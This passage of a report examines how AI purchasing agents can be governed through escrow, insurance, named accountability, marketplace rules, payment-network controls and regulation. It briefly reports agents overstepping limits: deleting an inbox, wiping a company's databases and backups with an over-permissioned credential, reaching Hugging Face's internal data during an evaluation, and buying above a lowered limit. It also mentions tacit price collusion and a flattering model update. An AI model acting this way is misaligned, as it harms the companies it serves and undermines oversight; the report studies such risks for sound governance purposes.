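Hua's team, from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two start-ups, published the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026. It is a set of open-source rules for holding and releasing money when an AI agent does a job. Safety research makes failures rarer, but "probability is not a guarantee", as Hua told Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

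The rules depend on what the user puts at risk. If an agent makes a slide deck, the user can lose only the fee, so escrow is enough. If it exchanges currency, the user has to hand over funds before anyone can check the result. For jobs like this, the standard adds an underwriter, a company that assesses the risk, charges a premium and promises to repay covered losses.

The valve order involves both kinds of risk. Escrow can protect the payment until the supplier delivers. But if the pump maker rents its purchasing agent for, say, $50 an order and the agent sends $18,000 to a thief, a refund of the fee recovers only $50.

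Hua and colleagues illustrate the process with a user called Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. **Request.** Andy's AI assistant sends the job to another company's currency agent, with a deadline and an offer of a $0.50 fee.
2. **Negotiation.** The currency agent asks for $2. Both sides sign an agreement at that price, and every later step refers to its hash.
3. **Transaction.** The assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow. An underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20, provided that the currency agent puts up $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium, the currency agent locks up its $1, and the system releases the $10. The currency agent then makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt.
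4. **Evaluation.** An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement.
5. **Closure.** If the exchange succeeded, the currency agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the $2 back and can file a claim for the $10.

The fee and the $10 are handled separately because the currency agent has to earn the fee but needs the $10 to do the work. The paper calls the $10 the "principal", in the financial sense of a sum of money. A claimant must state what went wrong and the amount lost, and provide evidence. The underwriter then pays the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller.

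If the currency agent loses all $10 and the policy covers it, Andy loses only the $0.20 premium. The underwriter pays $10 but keeps the premium and the $1 collateral, so it loses $8.80. At these prices, the underwriter breaks even if about 1 job in 45 fails this way.

The assistant can't release the $10 without a second signature from either Andy or the underwriter. If Andy had requested the job directly, either his signature or the underwriter's would be enough. Requiring two signatures in the assistant's case is a promising form of dual control because an underwriter that signs carelessly has to pay for the mistake, while a busy manager usually doesn't.

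Andy still has to act at least once. He normally pays the premium, but if he declines cover or the currency agent refuses to post collateral, he signs a statement accepting the whole risk instead. A company with thousands of orders would presumably want to authorise its premiums in bulk.

### Testing the standard in a simulation

The simulation included 5,000 jobs in which users handed over funds. The median amount was about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. A failed job lost the whole amount. The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs, and agents' owners became less willing to post it as the required amount rose. Users bought cover if the premium was below their rough estimate of the expected loss. If an owner refused to post collateral, the user went ahead without cover half the time.

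When the underwriter charged exactly the expected loss, users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup it finished $3,419 ahead. A 100% markup drove most users away, cutting the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% at no markup to 12.6%, and the reduction in losses to 24%.

The 61% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it leaves out premiums. An insured user counts as losing nothing, but when the underwriter charges only the expected loss, premiums on average equal payouts, so users as a group fund their own claims. They still benefit, since most people would rather pay a few dollars than risk losing everything. Collateral did more to reduce the total damage. It made the agents' owners pay part of each loss and prevented some risky jobs, so failures fell by 12% to 23%.

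The underwriter's debt is also partly bad luck. An underwriter that charges premiums equal to its expected losses breaks even on average, so a single run is roughly as likely to end below zero as above it. No insurer could charge so little for long, because it would have no way to rebuild its reserves after a bad run.

Misjudging the risk was far more expensive. In one extreme setting, the underwriter failed to recognise any risk and provided cover for free. Users chose the cover for 82% of jobs and the underwriter lost $67,483, so high uptake is a poor sign that an insurance scheme is working.

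Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as deliberately minimal, and they did not try to match real failure rates. The simulation assumes that jobs fail independently, everyone learns the true outcome, and nobody files a false claim. All three assumptions are doubtful for purchasing agents.

### Pricing the valve order

The price of insurance starts from the expected loss:

**premium = p × L × (1 + m)**

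Here p is the probability of a loss, L is its size and m is the insurer's markup, which pays for administration, reserves and profit. Suppose there is a 2% chance of losing the full $18,000 on the valve order. The expected loss is 0.02 × $18,000 = $360, and a 25% markup gives a premium of $450.

If the true chance is 4%, the expected loss is $720 and the insurer loses $270 per order on average. Over 1,000 orders, it would lose $270,000 instead of earning $90,000.

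An insurer that expects 2% of orders to fail might not notice for some time that the actual rate is 4%. At 4%, a batch of 100 orders still produces two claims or fewer about 23% of the time. By the time the insurer has seen enough orders to be sure, the agent's supplier may have switched to a new model with a different failure rate.

Records of past failures are also hard to interpret. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's inbox. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, and the same agent may behave differently next time.

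*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using tests until there are enough insurance claims to learn from. Ordinary trials, which would have to resemble real purchases, would estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attacks would show how bad a failure could get. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents.

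Better checks should make insurance cheaper. If confirming bank details and blocking duplicate orders cut the pump maker's risk from 2% to 0.5%, the premium would fall from $450 to $112.50. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers take up to 25% off premiums for good security, and nuclear insurers have varied theirs by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

An insurer that charged every customer the same price would soon cover mostly large orders. At a flat $450 per order, nobody would insure a $90 box of sample valves, but a company placing $100,000 orders would get a bargain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that a flat price in a simulated portfolio overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and gave some financial firms a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The paper proposes pricing each job based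 on the customer, the task and a log of the agent's actions. This requires an agent with a defined role and limited permissions, because jobs done by an unrestricted agent have too little in common to compare.

### When one fault causes every claim

Insurance pools payments from many customers to cover the few who make claims. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay $450 to insure an $18,000 order. The insurer collects $450,000, which covers 25 claims, and expects 20. With 10,000 companies, it collects enough for 250 claims and expects 200, and the chance that claims exceed the money collected falls below 1 in 1,000.

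Pooling the risk works only if the orders fail independently. Suppose all the companies use agents built on the same AI model. Each order has a 1% chance of failing by itself, and there is also a 1% chance each year that an update makes the model misread "per box" as "per valve" and ruin every order. Each company's risk is still about 2%, so the premium still looks right.

In a normal year, the insurer pays 10 of its 1,000 customers a total of $180,000 and keeps $270,000. After several such years, a rival might cut its premium to $250. When the faulty update arrives, all 1,000 customers claim, for a total of $18 million, which is 40 times the annual premiums at the original price. With 10,000 customers, the claims would total $180 million, still 40 times the premiums.

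Xu and colleagues show why adding customers doesn't help. As the number of jobs grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

**q(1 − q)(S − I)²**

where q is the probability of the shared fault, S is the average claim per job when it strikes, and I is the average claim when it doesn't. In the example, q is 1%, S is $18,000 and I is $180, so the standard deviation stays near $1,770 per order however many customers join. With independent 2% risks it would be about $80 for 1,000 orders and $25 for 10,000.

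The insurer could hold $18 million in reserve, but if investors expect 10% a year on that money, the reserve alone would cost $1,800 per customer, four times the premium. Or it could allow no more than a quarter of its customers to use the same model. One faulty model would then cost the insurer $4.5 million, which is still ten times the premiums it collects in a year, and with four models in use, a year with a faulty model would come about four times as often.

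Companies already rely on few AI models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the business market for access to them. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models too flattering and withdrew it about a week later. That fault was fairly harmless for purchasing, but it reached many users at once. A backup model from another company reduces the danger from such faults if the agent's software notices the fault and switches.

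*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers the combined losses of many customers from one model's failure. For now, insurers mostly exclude widespread failures by model providers and keep their coverage limits low. This protects insurers but leaves customers without cover for the event they could do least to prevent. The exclusions can also lead to disputes, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused the loss.

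### Who decides whether the job succeeded

Escrow and insurance both need somebody to decide whether the agent did its job. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) argues that current payment systems for agents assume such a decision but provide no neutral way to make it. The gap is real, although the paper is promoting its own system to fill it. Andy's evaluator could check a bank receipt in seconds, but an evaluator of the valve order would need an independent count from the dock and probably a pressure test.

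Software can settle payment for some jobs by itself. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a blockchain program that holds money in escrow and pays an agent when the agent submits a mathematical proof that it completed a calculation. This suits agents that nobody can sue, but no such proof exists for the delivery of physical goods.

An evaluator can also be dishonest. *SoK* warns that a compromised evaluator could approve bad work or reject good work, and suggests that evaluators post a bond that they forfeit for misconduct. The bond has to be large enough to outweigh a bribe. If a supplier of scrap metal offers the evaluator half of the $18,000, a $1,000 bond will do little to deter the evaluator. But honest evaluators have to post the bond too, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that larger stakes raise the cost of honest work. Locking up $18,000 for 30 days costs an evaluator about $148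 if it could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money, which is a lot to add to an ordinary valve order.

The agreement must also define success. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the evaluator reports only a pass or a fail, which doesn't suit a partial delivery, such as 380 valves out of 400. The pump maker and its supplier could divide the order into 20 lots of 20, so that 19 lots would pass and one would fail.

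### Careless users and false claims

Insurance, like a guaranteed refund, can make a company careless. In the earlier example of changed bank details, 1 message in 100 was fraudulent, and a phone call that cost $7 saved $180 on average. If the insurer repays every loss in full, the pump maker saves $7 by not calling, and the insurer loses $180 on average.

A deductible, or excess, can restore the incentive to make the call. With a $1,000 deductible, skipping the call costs the pump maker 1% × $1,000 = $10 on average, so the call is worth making. With a $500 deductible, skipping the call costs only $5, so the pump maker would do better not to make it. The insurer could instead require the call as a condition of cover, but then it needs a way to check that somebody made it.

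Some customers will make false claims. The pump maker could deliberately order the wrong part and blame the agent, or a buyer and a supplier could invent an order and share the payout. If false claims raised the share of orders that lead to a payout from 2% to 3%, the premium would rise from $450 to $675, and honest customers would pay most of the difference. Insurers therefore need records that neither the buyer nor the supplier can alter, such as signed mandates and bank statements.

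### Harm that money can't repair

If a warehouse vehicle crushes a visiting truck driver's hand, liability insurance can pay for treatment and lost wages, though money can't restore the hand. Escrow can't compensate the driver, who isn't a party to the agreement. Hua and colleagues designed their standard around financial losses, and they acknowledge that privacy violations, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed price. A court can set an amount after the harm occurs, but an underwriter has to estimate it in advance.

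Compensation can also make a company too willing to take risks. If insuring against injuries costs less than fitting a better brake, a company that looks only at its own costs will buy the insurance instead. This is a good reason to keep safety rules that companies must follow even if they are insured.

Insurers have sometimes helped prevent injuries because they save money when fewer people get hurt. In 1894, US property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that might cause fires. Insurers came to commonly require its mark, and building codes later relied on its standards. Trout and colleagues want similar standards for agents, though these would need updating much more often than a standard for sprinklers.

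### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

Most existing policies did not mention AI, so a company could argue that they covered losses caused by an agent. Insurers have begun to exclude such losses. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the exclusion (form CG 40 47) applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, defined broadly enough to include any trained system that can create text, images or code. An agent built on a language model would fit that definition.

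The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for other business policies, including those that cover directors and professional errors. US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms, Trout and colleagues report. An exclusion takes effect only if the insurer adds it to a policy, but customers may not notice the addition. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can reduce cover by revising definitions instead of adding one conspicuous AI clause. Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

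Those policies do exist. Leung and colleagues list these among others:

- **Armilla** launched AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.
- **AIUC** emerged in July 2025 with cover of up to $50 million for agents, tied to an audit of the customer's system.
- **Munich Re** has insured guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Its subsidiary HSB added a liability policy for small businesses in March 2026.

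It is hard to tell how well these policies pay. Leung's team studied insurers' public descriptions, not the contracts, and no detailed claims data are public for any of the AI products. The policies may also cover the wrong risks. Seven products cover "model drift", in which an AI system gets worse as conditions change, but a follow-up study of 3,054 public incidents found none caused by it. Three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

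Cyber insurers have been less inclined to exclude AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most are clarifying how their existing policy wording applies to AI. QBE says its policies still cover an ordinary cyber incident if AI contributed to it. Cases without an attacker are harder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS used a credential with too many permissions to delete the company's working databases and their backups in nine seconds (Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*). Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event.

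For the pump maker, the likely position is roughly this:

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's login and sends himself $18,000 | Cyber or crime | The policy may cover repairs to the computers but not the stolen money |
| A false invoice deceives the agent | Crime | The wording may require the thief to have deceived an employee |
| The agent orders 4,000 valves | AI-specific | Few companies have such a policy, and it may exclude faults in the underlying model |
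| A vehicle following a language model's plan injures a visiting driver | General liability | The insurer may have added Verisk's exclusion |

Even with two policies in place, each insurer may expect the other to pay. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* points out that the agent's developer can blame the customer's settings, while the customer can blame the developer.

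A start-up called Harbor raised $10 million in 2026 to combine insurance with prevention. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). An insurer that also runs the execution check has a strong reason to make it work, since it pays for the bad decisions it fails to block. But it would also save money by blocking too much, and the pump maker would bear the cost if that delayed its valves.

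## Who can impose limits when agents cross organisations

An insurer such as Harbor can block an agent's decisions only because its customer agreed to let it. Spending limits and emergency stops also depend on someone having the power to grant, reduce or revoke an agent's authority. Inside the pump maker, it is fairly easy to say who has that power. It gets harder when the purchasing agent deals with other companies' agents, because the pump maker can't reconfigure or switch off those agents.

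### Three lines inside one company

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a July 2026 revision of the model, written mainly for boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged. Managers in the first line run the work and own its risks. Specialists in the second line advise them, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, independently examine the whole arrangement and report to the board.

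The pump maker's purchasing manager would be in the first line. The manager gives the agent its $20,000 budget and can lower it or revoke the mandate at any time. A risk specialist in the finance department might ask why the limit is $20,000 if most orders cost less than $3,000. An auditor would test whether the limit works and whether anyone listened to the specialist.

But the auditor can't switch the agent off. Under the model, auditors don't make management decisions, because they would later have to judge their own work. In an earlier paper, the IIA has them decline to give assurance on any activity they were recently responsible for. So an auditor who finds that the agent can exceed its budget has to persuade the manager, or else go to the board, which can overrule the manager. That could take weeks. Like a broker with a kill switch, the pump maker should decide in advance who outside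 the purchasing department may halt the agent immediately.

The second line is also less independent than it may look. The earlier paper describes it as part of management, whoever it reports to, and allows one person to hold both first-line and second-line roles. If the finance specialist's bonus depends on the money the agent saves, the specialist may challenge less firmly. A small manufacturer may have no internal auditor, since the law doesn't require one everywhere. It could instead pay an outside accountant to do some of the same tests.

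### Why a named person stays accountable

Reid and colleagues argue that every agent needs an identifiable owner who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. Holding the agent itself responsible achieves nothing, because a company can delete a faulty agent and start an identical copy a minute later.

Some failures also can't be traced to a single agent. Suppose one of the pump maker's agents reduces the stock of spare valves to save money, another picks a cheaper supplier with slower delivery, and a third books the truck for the last possible day. Each choice is reasonable, but together they stop production when the truck breaks down. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. The company should name an owner for the whole process beforehand, because if it waits to find out which agent caused the stoppage, it may find nobody responsible.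 It should also give each agent its own login and, when one agent serves several managers, record who asked for what.

UK financial firms already have to name people in this way under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime began in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. Named managers must be able to show that they took reasonable steps to control their area of the business. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required managers to do everything personally. A bank executive therefore doesn't have to approve every payment an agent makes, but should be able to show that somebody set sensible limits and tested them.

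The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, reminded firms in November 2026 that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their duties when the firm uses agents, Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a parliamentary committee wanted practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice in October, but in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A manager who risks a personal penalty under a vague standard may well ban agents, or require human approval for everything and end up with reviewers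 who approve without looking.

The regime doesn't apply to a pump maker, but listing one named person and a deputy for each agent takes almost no effort.

### The valve order in three settings

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their framework for the Australian government. It classifies each deployment by the pair of interacting agents that shares the least governance. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations share a set of rules. In an "open environment", the agents have no common authority.

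| | One organisation | Shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles the valve order | The pump maker's purchasing agent and its own accounts agent | The purchasing agent and a supplier's agent in a marketplace | The purchasing agent and an unknown seller's agent it found online |
| Who can stop the agents | The pump maker can stop both | Each company can stop its own, and the marketplace can suspend either | The pump maker can stop only its own |
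| How the buyer knows who it is dealing with | From its own records | From the marketplace's register | From whatever the seller chooses to show |
| How the buyer can cancel | By deleting the draft order | By using the agreed cancellation window | By asking the seller |
| Who settles a dispute | A manager | An arbitrator named in the rules | A court, if the buyer can find the seller |

Even a single company may fail to stop all its own agents. The purchasing agent might start three helper agents to collect quotes. If the manager then shuts down only the purchasing agent, the helpers may keep asking for quotes. Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown on to every helper and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

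A company can also leave this setting without noticing. Suppose the pump maker's agent has always emailed a salesperson at the valve supplier, and the supplier then gives that inbox to an AI agent. The pump maker has changed nothing, but its agent, which was tested only on human replies, now deals with software that another company controls.

### What shared rules can replace

A marketplace can restore some of the lost control by agreement. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days, during which the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company cannot undo the purchase by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute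 process.

Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented this. The marketplace could also require both agents to restate the terms in a fixed format before they commit, followed by a clearance period in which either company can withdraw. The fixed format would also help with misunderstandings, because the marketplace can define words such as "deadline" once for everyone. Without a shared definition, the pump maker's agent might take "deadline" to mean the day the valves arrive, while the supplier's agent takes it to mean the day they leave the factory. Both could then agree to 1 March and the valves would still be late.

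The burden of cancellation windows falls mostly on sellers. With a free 24-hour window, the pump maker's agent could order 400 valves at $45, keep looking, and cancel if it found them for $43. That would save $800, but the first supplier would have set aside stock for nothing. An agent can do this on every order, without the effort or embarrassment that might deter a human buyer. A 5% cancellation fee, or $900 on this order, would outweigh the $800 saving, but would still be worth paying to cancel an accidental second order for $18,000.

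The rules also need to specify an arbitrator and what counts as evidence. Otherwise each company can produce its own log showing that its agent behaved correctly.

A marketplace can see some problems that no single buyer can. Suppose five suppliers' pricing agents each learn that the others quickly match price cuts and often follow price rises. The price of a valve could drift from $45 to $50 without the agents exchanging any messages, and the pump maker would pay $2,000 more. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, though these were not language models. The suppliers profit from higher prices, so they have little reason to restrain their agents. The marketplace could look for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved, though it would need some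 independence from the sellers who pay its fees.

### What disappears in the open

If the pump maker's purchasing agent finds an unknown seller through a public directory, nobody has promised the company a cancellation window or an arbitrator. Contract law still applies, but the pump maker has to work out whom to sue and in which country. A seller with a bad record can also return the next day under another name, because nobody issues identities that every agent must use.

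Reputation scores are a poor substitute because one dishonest seller can register many agents that praise each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is roughly 88 agents per owner, so 50 good reviews from different agents might come from one person.

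Withdrawing authority is also harder because, without a central register, a company can't reliably tell everyone who might accept its agent's credentials that it has cancelled them. Credentials that expire quickly suit a one-hour purchase better than an agent that works for months. If a fault spreads through several marketplaces and tool directories, no operator can halt them all. Reid and colleagues add that it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped other people's business to contain a fault.

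One organisation's failure can affect another that never agreed to deal with its agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 reached internal data at Hugging Face, which had to stop the activity on its own systems. An affected company can block an agent from its own computers, but it can't change the agent's instructions, end the test or stop the agent from going elsewhere.

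Companies choose whether to deploy agents in the open setting. The pump maker can mostly avoid it by restricting its agent to approved suppliers, and it loses little by doing so because it has bought valves before and knows who sells them. But a company that wants its agent to search the whole internet for bargains can either give the agent so few powers that a dishonest seller can't do much damage, or rely on voluntary identity standards that many sellers haven't adopted.

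### Denton's case for payment networks

In a September 2025 post on a Bank of England staff blog, Denton proposed governing agents through banks and card networks. The proposal is attractive because nearly every seller wants to be paid, so it could reach even a seller the pump maker has never heard of. The blog's views aren't necessarily the Bank's.

Governments had already considered controlling AI through advanced computer chips, because chips are easy to count and few companies make them. But chips matter most while a company trains a model. Denton wanted a comparable point of control for models already in use, and argues that finance has the right properties:

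- **It is quantifiable.** A bank can set a limit of $18,000, whereas nobody can easily set a limit on "influence" or "harm".
- **It is concentrated.** Most payments pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems.
- **It is detectable.** Those companies can see the payments they handle.
- **It is excludable.** They can refuse a payment or close an account.

Denton also argues that money makes agents much more capable, because they can use it to hire people for tasks they can't do, rent computers to run more copies of themselves, or buy advertising to influence opinion. Denton claims that an AI system can't act at a meaningful scale in today's economy without money. This seems too strong, since an agent could do a lot of damage with a stolen password and no money. But the claim is fair for purchasing, where an agent that can't pay is of limited use.

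Denton suggests five possible measures, which would apply to the pump maker roughly like this:

1. **Registration.** The company would have to register any account or digital wallet its agent controls.
2. **Stricter management of APIs.** The bank would put tighter controls on the software connections agents use to reach accounts.
3. **Restrictions and caps.** The bank could limit the account to buying parts, or to $20,000 a month.
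4. **Flagging and escalation.** Unusual payments, such as five transfers to a new supplier in a minute, would go to a person.
5. **Powers to deny service.** In a high-risk situation, an authority could have agents cut off using powers prepared in advance.

Under these measures, people would keep their existing freedom over their money, while agents would operate under separate limits. Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling". AI researchers use "unhobbling" for changes that make a trained model more capable without much more computing power, such as giving it tools. In Denton's version, an agent gets access to money, and somebody can later revoke that access. If fears about agents prove exaggerated, the authorities can relax the limits.

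Denton leaves open who should hold these powers. A central bank might handle threats to financial stability, a consumer regulator might keep the register, and industry bodies might set the API standards. Alternatively, a new authority could hold all the powers.

Someone would have to pay the outstanding bills after a suspension. If the pump maker's agent has ordered valves for payment on delivery and the bank then suspends the agent's account, the company still owes $18,000 for the valves. The bank should block new purchases by the agent but let a named person at the company pay existing debts.

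### Cryptocurrency

An agent might avoid these controls entirely by holding cryptocurrency, which does not require a bank account. Denton replies that most important economic activity, including procurement and hiring, still runs through the regulated system. An agent that earns cryptocurrency usually needs an exchange to turn it into dollars, and regulators can monitor the exchange. Denton also expects large companies to emerge even in decentralised networks, because complex systems tend to develop central points.

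Sanctions on Tornado Cash provide a partial test. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. When the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, froze tokens at the listed addresses, much as Denton would predict. But the program kept running because nobody could switch it off. In November 2024, a US appeals court decided that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning code that nobody owned or could change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

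Denton's reply works well for the valve order, because the supplier presumably has to pay its workers and buy metal in ordinary money. It works less well for an agent that sells data to other agents and spends the proceeds on computing power, because that agent might never need to exchange its cryptocurrency for dollars. Such payments still seem to be tiny, judging by Gong and colleagues' blockchain sample.

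### Agents using human accounts

Registration works only if owners register their agents. Denton accepts that the boundary between human and AI activity will blur but doesn't explain how a bank would detect an unregistered agent that uses its owner's login.

The rule could even put careful companies at a disadvantage, because a company that registers its agent gets a cap and extra checks that a careless one avoids by sharing the manager's password with its agent. Applying the caps to everybody would cover both companies, but people would lose the freedom that the two tiers were supposed to protect. It might be better to make registered accounts more attractive. If banks refunded agents' mistakes only on registered accounts, the pump maker would have a good reason to use one.

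### What money-laundering controls suggest

Denton cites anti-money-laundering and sanctions controls as evidence that financial companies can enforce public rules. Banks must already identify their customers, watch for suspicious payments and block people on official lists. However, much of the long record of these controls is discouraging.

Financial crime controls catch very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. The controls are also expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so has an interest in the subject, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023.

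The limits that banks impose also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report, it estimated that about 80% limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk categories because those customers attracted closer regulatory attention. A bank loses little by turning away a small business that handles a lot of cash, but it may be fined millions for missing a money launderer. Banks could treat small companies that use AI agents the same way.

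Denton replies that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, provided it creates enough friction to discourage bad behaviour. This argument has some merit, because seizure figures exclude crimes that people abandoned when moving the money was too difficult. The 0.2% figure therefore understates the controls' effect by an unknown amount.

Money launderers also try hard to hide, whereas the owner of an agent stuck in a loop wants the bank to notice. The low detection rate is therefore a better guide to how banks would cope with a criminal's agent than with the pump maker's. The problem of wrongful exclusion carries over to both, because harmful payments are rare. Suppose agents make a million payments a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitoring system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce

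**0.9 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 90 + 9,999 = 10,089 alerts**

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be correct. If the bank suspended an agent after every alert, it would block almost 10,000 legitimate payments a day, possibly including the pump maker's $18,000.

Denton argues that policies that overreach can be scaled back. That helps future users, but it won't recover the week of production the pump maker lost. A suspended customer needs a reason, a person to appeal to and a deadline for the decision. Of Denton's measures, caps avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on guessing who is dangerous.

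### Power in a few companies

Payment networks make a good control point because a few companies run them, but this also gives those companies a lot of power over everyone else. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had been publishing secret US government documents, without a court order requiring them to. WikiLeaks later began accepting bitcoin, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local card-payment company to resume processing donations.

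The temptation to misuse limits on agents is often commercial. Banks that lose deposits when agents move customers' idle cash have a reason to call those agents unsafe. A card network that sells its own agent services could find fault with a rival's. Denton says that the infrastructure must account openly for the legal relationship between people and their agents, and imagines public bodies holding some of the powers. That would be safer than leaving the decisions to the networks, as long as the rules are public and a court can review them. But a government can also misuse a payment ban, and can apply it to every network at once.

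### What regulators can order now

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, begins to set out what the regulator expects from companies that offer agents, including technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator worries most about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. Companies must work out which of these activities need its authorisation. A product that only explains bank statements may not need authorisation at launch, but may need it later if an update lets it move money.

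The FSB's guidance sets expectations but is voluntary. Legislation in the UK, the EU and the US gives regulators stronger powers, though most of these were not designed for agents.

| | What regulators can order | Whom the order reaches |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | The FCA can require a firm to stop a particular activity, immediately if necessary | Firms that the FCA authorises |
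| UK: the same act's rules on critical third parties | Financial regulators can direct a supplier to take or stop an action | Suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical |
| EU: AI Act | The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusing | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act | As a last resort, national regulators can make a bank suspend its use of a supplier's service | Banks and other financial firms that use a critical technology supplier |
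| US: Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Bank regulators can order a bank to stop unsafe practices and can limit its activities | Banks and people connected with them |
| US: Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC can order a company to stop unfair or deceptive practices | Most businesses, but not banks |

UK and US financial regulators can limit agents mainly through the firms that use them. If a British bank's agent sent payments to the wrong people, the FCA could order the bank to turn it off that day. If the agent belonged to the bank's customer, the FCA would have to act through the bank's duties or through the agent's supplier, which might not need authorisation. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can act directly against the company behind the model, but only if the model is general-purpose. Most agents also include software from someone other than that company, which this power does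 not cover.

Some of the rules that would fill these gaps are late or missing. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, from a start-up with a commercial interest in the subject, notes that the EU has postponed its main obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into products. US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must still manage the risks of these systems under their general duties. If Congress passes the AI AGENT Act, the FTC will be able to remove agent providers from a register.

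Regulators that supervise one firm at a time may also miss problems that arise between firms. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, argues that as AI moves from recommending to acting, the risks shift towards system-wide harm. It calls for the FCA to use its own AI tools to detect these risks. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the review also suggests that the FCA ask the government for stronger powers over critical suppliers and over certain activities by firms it doesn't otherwise regulate.

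A regulator has no convenient way to stop the pump maker's agent. Buying valves isn't a financial service, so the FCA doesn't supervise it. A regulator could tell the company's bank to block payments by agents, but that would also affect the bank's other customers. Withdrawing the underlying model would halt the agents of every company that uses it, perhaps including an agent that orders spare parts for ambulances. The purchasing manager, the company's bank and the agent's supplier are still best placed to stop this one agent, and of the three only the manager is likely to know that the company no longer needs the valves.
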